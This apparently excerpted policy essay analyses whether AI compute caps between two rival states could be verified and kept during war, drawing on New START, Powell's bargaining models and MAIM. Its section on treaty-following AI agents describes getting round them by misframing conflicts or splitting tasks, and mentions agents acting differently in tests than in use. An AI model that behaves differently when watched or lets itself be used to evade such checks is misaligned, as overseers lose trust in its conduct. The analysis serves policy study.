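A verification agreement works only if B can see what A is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to monitor AI development. It assumes strong political will to cooperate, so we have to infer which of its methods would still work during a war.

They argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most of the technical methods needed years of research. In a war, A and B would lose that access and have only the technology.

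| Method | What it needs | Likely fate in a war between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and filming them | Inspectors in data centres | Inspectors leave, and A can cut the camera feeds |
| Chips that report their location | Secure chips and a link to outside servers | Works while A keeps the chips connected |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Physical access to install and check the limits | Lasts until A's engineers rewire the chips |
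| Re-running a sample of declared work | A data centre both sides trust | Stops |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff, or staff willing to talk | Interviews stop, leaks may continue |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Help from chipmaking countries | Continues if those countries stay out of the war |
| Satellites and spying | No cooperation | Continues, but can easily miss small clusters |

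Location reports are the most promising of the remote methods. A chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. The method fails if A extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

A would also be reluctant to tell B where its chips were, since Iran has already shown that data centres are targets. Scher and Thiergart note that the reports could be limited to a general location, which would help. But if the signals stopped, B might not know whether A was hiding something or B's own bombs had cut the cable.

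A and B could ask neutral inspectors to stay after the enemy's inspectors leave. During the Second World War, Swiss diplomats and Red Cross delegates visited prisoner-of-war camps in both Germany and the United States. But a wartime data centre may hold far more military secrets than a prison camp, so A would have to trust the neutrals not to pass on what they saw, even by accident.

Tracking new chips would matter more as a war went on, but A already has enough chips to break the cap. Even in the earlier example where extreme danger made the wartime limit hold, the limit would fail if B took more than about 14 months to notice a breach, and B might never notice a three-week run on a thousand hidden chips.

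### New START without inspectors

New START is a partial test of what a state can learn about a rival's weapons after inspections end. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Before the pandemic, each country inspected the other's bases about 18 times a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* reports that they also sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year.

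The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After suspending the treaty in 2023, Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in return.

American confidence in Russia's compliance then declined slowly. In its last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had complied throughout that year, but thought it was probably under the limit at the end. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reports that the department saw no significant activity above the limits in 2023, but warned that its confidence "will diminish over time".

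The U.S. State Department again could not determine whether Russia had kept to New START's warhead limit in 2024, according to its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads for part of the year. That assessment relied on satellites and other intelligence rather than inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

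After almost five years without inspections, the United States could still rule out a large breach but not a small one. That uncertainty was tolerable for nuclear weapons because a few extra warheads among 1,550 change very little, but it would not be tolerable for A and B, since a small hidden cluster is enough to break their cap.

A and B would also find it harder to spy on each other than the United States and Russia did under New START. Those two countries were not fighting each other, and the treaty barred them from interfering with each other's satellites. In a direct war, A and B would each try to block the other's surveillance.

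Access to bases can also become something to bargain with. Russia demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before Russia would resume its participation in New START. A might likewise offer to readmit B's inspectors only if B stopped an offensive.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes that nuclear rivals replace visits with remote sensing, using satellites to count missile launchers and bombers. B could watch A's largest data centres in the same way, but a thousand H100s need only a megawatt or two of power, so they would be easy to hide. Remote sensing would therefore be much better at policing a cap on very large runs than one at 10^23 FLOP.

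### Raising the price of a breach

In the earlier example, A gained 30 by cheating in wartime and lost 18 later. An extra penalty would have to take at least 12 from A to offset the net gain, or 24 if A thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty.

Domestic law is the simplest way to add a penalty. A could make it a crime to train above the cap during a war with B. This would do little to deter a president or party leader, but it would give engineers a reason to refuse an order and lawyers a reason to object. The law would reassure B more if A were a democracy with independent courts, though American judges have already deferred to the Pentagon on AI supply in wartime.

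The United States once had a law that tightened when war broke out. The Neutrality Acts of the 1930s barred arms sales to countries at war once the president had recognised that a war existed. In 1937 President Roosevelt avoided applying the ban to China and Japan, neither of which had declared war. He did apply it when war began in Europe in September 1939, but then asked Congress to lift it, which Congress did in November. The ban lasted two months, even though the United States was not fighting. Two months is longer than A would need to train a model at the peacetime cap, so a similar delay would have some value.

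A and B could also deposit money with a neutral country and forfeit it if they cheated, just as Schelling's house buyer would lose his bet. Hostile states have used a similar arrangement. Under the 1981 agreement that freed American hostages in Iran, $1 billion of Iran's money went into an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against Iran. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, and did so for about a decade before stopping.

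That account worked partly because the United States had already frozen the money. A and B would have to hand over their money voluntarily, and the sum would have to be large enough to matter to a government at war. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. Russia may not have expected the freeze, so this is weak evidence about whether a deposit would deter a state beforehand, but it suggests that a state already at war will accept very large losses.

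A neutral bank would also have to decide whether A had forfeited its deposit. It would need proof of a breach when monitoring was at its weakest, and would have to be willing to rule against a great power.

Chips might make a better penalty than money. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It would deny AI chips to countries that haven't joined. Chipmaking countries could similarly threaten to cut off whichever of A and B broke the cap first. But losing new chips would hurt a state only as its existing ones wore out or fell behind, so the threat would deter a state less if it hoped to win quickly than if it expected a long war.

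Allies could guarantee the agreement by promising to help the victim of a breach. Britain went to war in 1914 after Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality both had guaranteed in 1839, but Britain also had its own reasons to oppose Germany. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed that Germany would keep its troops out of the Rhineland. When German troops entered it in March 1936, neither guarantor acted. Guarantors seem to keep such promises when they would have wanted to act anyway.

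A's allies would find it particularly hard to punish A for cheating, since they would want A to win. They could threaten to withhold intelligence or spare parts, but B would probably expect them to ignore the cheating. The threat would be more believable if the allies feared an AI catastrophe more than A's defeat.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Governments may soon rely on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for work that officials and engineers do now. Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building these agents to obey their government unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty terms that its task might violate, weigh plausible readings of them and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance was too high.

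Suppose AI agents operate A's data centres, and in the second week of the war a general orders them to start a 10^24 FLOP run. They refuse, so the general has to find people who can start it by hand. This takes time, and some of those people may reveal the order.

Treaty-following AI agents are partly an answer to a problem that AI agents would create. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that agents loyal only to their government would make cheating easier, because they have no careers or freedom to lose and are less likely to leak. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Treaty-following agents would restore some of the resistance to cheating that human staff provide.

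Officials could still get round the agents by telling them that the fighting was a border incident, so that the peacetime cap applied, or by dividing the work so that no agent saw all of it. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent in a team might judge its own part legal even though the whole was not. An agent might also behave well in tests but differently in use, or favour readings of the treaty that suited its government.

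The main weakness is that A builds the agents and can replace them. It could retrain them, go back to an older model or switch to a company whose agents follow no treaty. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, another supplier had a deal within hours. A would also have to train each new generation of agents to follow the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having the agents themselves ensure that their successors comply. But this would require so much access and authority that most governments would refuse, and misaligned agents could abuse these powers.

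B could check that A was running an approved model, or ask that A's agents connect regularly to a certified server. Both checks need access that A could withdraw when war began. Scher and Thiergart think that, after a few years of research, developers could probably make current AI systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

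Treaty-following agents would be more useful against breaches that no government ordered. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier forum essay, points out that states act only through agents, so B has little reason to sign if A cannot show that its agents would carry out an order to comply. In past wars, restraint broke down most easily where individual soldiers could break the rules on their own. If A wanted to comply, treaty-following agents would make such breaches rarer, and A would have no reason to replace them.

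### Whether a government can bind itself

A common objection to most of these devices is that if A's government can override one, it protects B only until A decides to override it, and if A can't override it, A will be less willing to accept it. For example, A can repeal a law or retrain an agent once it has decided to cheat. Locked chips would be harder to escape, but Aarne and Petrie concede that major states might reject them for fear that a rival would find a way to unlock its own chips first.

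The objection is right about the extremes but leaves out devices that a government can override only slowly and in plain view. Suppose A needed two months to unlock its chips, and B could see the work begin. A might accept this, since it could still escape the limits if the war went badly. B would have time to unlock its own chips, so A would gain little by going first. But no one has shown that chips can be this hard to unlock, and B would need a way to watch them during the war.

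Two months would also cover the early part of a war, when Morrow found first violations of the laws of war were most likely, so a device that only made A hesitate could be worth having. But the risk of a first violation probably fell later partly because the governments most determined to break the rules had already done so, and a delay would only make those governments wait.

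## Whether the limits would invite an attack

The wartime cut takes effect only if A and B go to war, but it could also change how likely they are to fight. A state might start a preventive war because it expects its enemy to be stronger later, or a preemptive war because it thinks the enemy is about to attack and sees an advantage in striking first. Israel acted preventively when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons yet. Its destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 was closer to preemption, since Egyptian troops had already massed near Israel's border.

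Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the Perry World House collection that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually isn't. Writers on AI don't always distinguish the two. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney describes war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence as "pre-emptive", though the motive is preventive. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses "preemption" to mean releasing an unsafe AGI before a rival can release its own.

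### When a state attacks because it is falling behind

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that knew how a war would probably end should prefer a deal that divides the stakes the way the war would. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that states sometimes fail to make such a deal because each side hides its strength, or because a state cannot make a promise its rival believes. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a political scientist's post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the second problem occurs when a rising state promises not to exploit its future strength, since both sides know the promise will be worthless once that state dominates.

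Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large and fast a shift in power has to be before it leads to war. Suppose A is rising because its AI is improving faster, and B is wondering whether to attack. They are arguing over something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, and the winner of a war would keep it for good. With a discount factor of d, holding it forever is worth 1/(1 − d). Let p1 be A's chance of winning a war now, p2 its chance next year, and c the cost of a war to B. Attacking now is worth this much to B:

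(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c

If B waits, the most A can offer is the whole stake for this year, which is worth 1. From next year A will press its advantage until B is only just willing to give in rather than fight, so B can expect no more than a later war would bring it. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c]

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

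d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)²

The table shows this calculation for d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c = 5 in two cases, one where nothing restrains A's AI and one where A and B have a limit that both trust.

| | No limit | Trusted limit |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning next year (p2) | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| d × p2 − p1 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| c(1 − d)² | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value to B of attacking now | 0 | 0 |
| Value to B of waiting, at most | −1.7 | 0.28 |
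| What B does | Attacks | Waits |

B gains nothing from the war with or without the limit, but without the limit it expects to do even worse by waiting. B's choice between attacking and waiting changes at a p2 of about 0.61.

The figure of −1.7 is based on the assumption that a stronger A could demand more than the original stake, such as B's own territory or its independence. Governments would fear such demands from a rival with much better AI. If B could always avoid war by giving up only the stake, it would attack only if war cost it less than 4. At a cost of 3, B would still attack without the limit but wait if the limit were in place.

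The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in four equal yearly steps instead of a single step, B would not attack in any of those years, because each year A could offer B enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Powell warns that this way of counting costs understates the cost of war. B incurs c only once but could hold the stake forever, so as d approaches 1 the cost hardly matters and even a small shift leads to war. He finds it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys some share of the stake. Under that assumption, with the other numbers unchanged, B attacks in the first case if war would destroy less than about 18% of the stake, and in the second only if it would destroy less than about 2%. A nuclear war would destroy far more than 18%, so even the larger shift might not be enough to make B attack.

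### The advantage of striking first

Powell treats preemption as a similar problem that unfolds faster. A state that negotiates when it could attack gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which worsens its own odds of winning. Suppose each side would win 60% of the time if it struck first and 40% if the other did. By Powell's formula for patient states, a peaceful deal could then satisfy both only if war would destroy at least 17% of what they were fighting over.

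An AI limit could therefore lower the risk of war by slowing A's expected rise, which would make B less inclined to attack. It could also raise the risk by making a first strike more rewarding, which would make both sides more inclined to attack.

### Four ways the cut could start a war

No state has ever lived under a limit like the wartime cut, so what follows is reasoning rather than a record of what happened.

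If A and B expected a war, each would want to train as much as it could while the higher cap still applied, because it could keep using the finished models once the fighting started. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could in principle complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. A state could therefore train a set of models for different military tasks in the last few days of a crisis without breaking the agreement. But B would see A's data centres running at full capacity and might conclude that A was preparing to attack.

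The cut could also make surprise attacks more rewarding, because the attacker chooses when it takes effect. An attacker could finish its own training first and attack while its victim is halfway through a run. A state would be more tempted to attack if the cut hurt its rival more. If state A relies on AI and state B on ships and soldiers, B's odds of winning improve as soon as the war begins. B might use those odds to demand concessions instead of fighting, but if it expected A to refuse, it would have one more reason to attack.

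B could also start a small fight to trigger the cut. Suppose A is a week into a training run that worries B, and B has no large run. B's navy fires on one of A's patrol boats. If this counts as armed conflict, A has to stop its run. A and B could guard against this by requiring, say, two weeks of continuous fighting before the cut applied, but they could then fight a short and very destructive war under the peacetime cap. A might also refuse to stop because it believed B had staged the incident, and B could then accuse A of breaking the agreement.

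B might also attack because it suspected A of cheating. In the table, A's chance of winning next year is 58% if it keeps the limit and 80% if there is no limit. If B isn't sure which case applies, it should attack once it puts the chance that A is secretly cheating above about 14%. Monitoring would have to be very good to keep B's suspicion below that level in a crisis, when inspectors would be preparing to leave.

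A could try to reassure B by shutting down the data centre that B suspected. But A would then have less computing power, and so be weaker, when B made its next demand. Powell discusses this kind of bargaining over sources of military strength, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. In the models he examines, states can avoid war if each concession shifts power only a little, but one that shifts it a lot at once can lead to fighting. A would therefore find it easier to let B inspect one building at a time than to close its largest site.

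B would also worry about secret cheating under a constant cap. The wartime trigger adds two other dangers. It would give the two states a deadline to race against, and either state could tighten the other's limit by starting a war or staging an incident.

### How the limits could make war less likely

If B believed A would keep the limits during a war, it would not fear that A would rapidly advance its AI once the fighting began, so it would have less reason to try to defeat A with one quick attack. B could also safely wait in peacetime, as in the second column of the table.

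A constant cap would provide most of this benefit, as long as both sides expected it to survive a war. B fears a sprint to 10^26 FLOP or beyond, which would break either limit. Cutting the wartime cap from 10^24 to 10^23 would change A's chance of winning much less than preventing that sprint would, since one more run at 10^24 would be unlikely to decide a war. The wartime cut would therefore add dangers without calming B much further, unless war made even 10^24 runs dangerous in themselves.

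The limits might also make AI facilities less tempting targets, because an enemy gains less by bombing a data centre if nobody there is training a decisive new model. But armies would still use the same buildings to run the models they already had. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it, even if AI had nothing to do with the cause of the war.

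Inspections would also show each side where to strike, and could reveal much more. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look alike and are used throughout an economy. An inspector with enough access to tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Monitoring that only counted chips would reveal less than the inspections Vaynman and Volpe have in mind.

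Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" instead. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with separate hardware or hidden digital marks, and would deny the technology to countries that refused. If it worked, an attacker could tell which data centres served the army and might spare the others. They think such an agreement can last only if a state cannot keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it. Their analysis covers only peacetime, and both conditions would be harder to meet in a war between A and B.

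Limits could remove one other motive for war. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Eisenhower did not attack, but Powell uses the letter to show how a state that can deter its rival might still attack because one war looks cheaper than arming forever. A cap on AI would save A and B money in peacetime, although AI is only part of their defence spending.

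### How often states strike first

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among interstate wars since 1816. He found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. He thought that fear of an imminent attack was not the only motive even in those three.

Attacking first damages a state politically, which may help explain why preemptive war is so rare. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack within hours. They chose not to strike first, largely to keep American support. A government that attacked a rival that had just come under the wartime cut would also risk losing support, because its allies would see it as the aggressor.

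Reiter's finding is less reassuring when a state suspects its rival of cheating, because that state has a preventive motive to attack, and preventive attacks on weapons programmes are more common. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. A and B are large states that could hurt each other badly, so even a well-founded suspicion would probably have to be very serious before either attacked.

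### Whether AI could shift power that quickly

Fearon returned to the subject 30 years later in the Perry World House collection. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let any state conquer a rival that has nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. It could not rehearse this, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys or hiding weapons where the attacker was not watching.

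Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the side losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which side cares more about what they are fighting over. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet nobody has invaded it since it acquired nuclear weapons. If he is right, even a large lead in AI would hardly change the chance of conquering a nuclear-armed state, and a state falling behind would have little reason to attack. He concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first justifies neither an intense arms race nor a preemptive attack.

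Fearon's argument is weaker for disputes over smaller pieces of territory. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a planned nuclear first strike is less likely than a war that starts because both sides are afraid during a crisis. In such a crisis, A and B would also be rushing to finish their training runs before the lower cap applied.

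Leaders might also attack because of what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Mueller argues that their expectations matter more for deterrence than how fast the technology is advancing. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no other country could constrain it. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%. If two people who have studied the question can disagree by that much, A's and B's intelligence agencies could too.

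In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small and uneven steps. A country might pull ahead in one field but not in others, and its discoveries would take years to turn into factories and weapons. In the earlier calculation, B did not attack when A's rise took four years instead of one, which supports his view that gradual progress would be safer. According to Mazarr, American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden defeat. Mueller adds that China might be happy to let the United States go first and then copy what works, in which case an attack would be self-defeating. But Mazarr concedes that these attitudes could change if one side came to see a single breakthrough as decisive.

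### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that great powers deter one another, and so keep the peace, by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would secretly disrupt its training runs or, if necessary, physically damage its data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would make the attempt. The threat is also meant to discourage projects that might lose control of their AI.

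Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also think neither state would know when to attack, since AI development does not become intolerable at any obvious point and spies would give only a rough idea of a rival's progress. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence reverses its logic, because each side in the Cold War could be fairly calm knowing it could retaliate after a first strike, whereas under MAIM each side has to strike before it is too late.

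A and B's cap would answer the objection about timing, because both have agreed to a clear limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. A saboteur would also need to disable only the forbidden run, not the whole industry. But B would still have to find that run, which is very hard if a thousand hidden chips are enough to break the cap. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that the threat of preventive war can stop a state from arming if its rival would see it doing so. When the rival can't see clearly, it may attack a programme that doesn't exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. The threat of sabotage therefore works best where monitoring is already good.

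The threat would add little once a war between A and B had begun, because each would already be attacking the other. Before a war it could be dangerous. B's agents would be looking for ways into A's data centres, and if A discovered them during a crisis, it would have trouble telling preparations for sabotage from preparations for war.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, he also wants them to gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to hurt, partly by dispersing and protecting data centres. That is hard to reconcile with A and B's agreement, which requires each to show the other where its chips are. Mueller describes the same conflict more generally. A state can discourage attack by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its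 rival, but it cannot make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival.

### What a leading state could do to reassure its rival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might no longer matter once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its present leaders might also be sincere, but they may later be replaced, or power may change their minds.

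Their model shows why some sacrifices would not help. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it outweighs the gain from breaking it. But a government could not prove that it is peaceful by destroying a tenth of its chips. An aggressive government would be just as willing to do this, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it builds up its lead. For A and B, this means that accepting an agreement that demands large sacrifices proves little about a state's intentions, and that the agreement has to penalize the state that breaks it.

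Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps, such as regular diplomacy and rules that make American AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. They would also give Congress more say over first strikes, which would require careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A similar definition could miss an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

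They also suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is better than depositing money, because the United States could leave the chips there indefinitely and still use them. But a much stronger United States might take them back by force, so the host would have to be ready to destroy them at once. In a war between A and B, the host would also be a target for whichever side had fewer chips there.

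None of these steps would satisfy a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain. They might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would want to use it against them.

The earlier numbers show how much those doubts could matter. Suppose B would certainly lose a later war if all three fears about A came true, and A would otherwise have a 58% chance of winning. B should then attack if it thinks the chance of all three coming true is above about 7%. If B gives each fear a 50% chance, and the three are independent, the combined chance is 12.5% and B attacks. If A can persuade B that A is only 25% likely to want to use the advantage, the combined chance falls to just over 6% and B waits. A's promises would therefore have to change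 B's view of A's intentions quite a lot, though they would not have to win B's complete trust.

Patell and Guest's most speculative ideas would penalise only a state that attacked first. One is a weapon that cannot fire until an enemy has attacked. Another is a system that automatically locks a state's own data centres or weapons if that state strikes first. Both require a machine to judge who started the fighting, and each side would have reason to fool it.

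A and B could borrow this principle by applying the wartime cut only to the state that attacked first. An attacker would then gain nothing by choosing when the war starts, and a state that staged an incident would face the cut itself. A and B would still need a way to decide who had attacked first, and B could try to provoke A into attacking. An attacker would also be very unlikely to train at a tenth of its victim's level during the war. If the agreement survived, both states would probably train at the peacetime cap.
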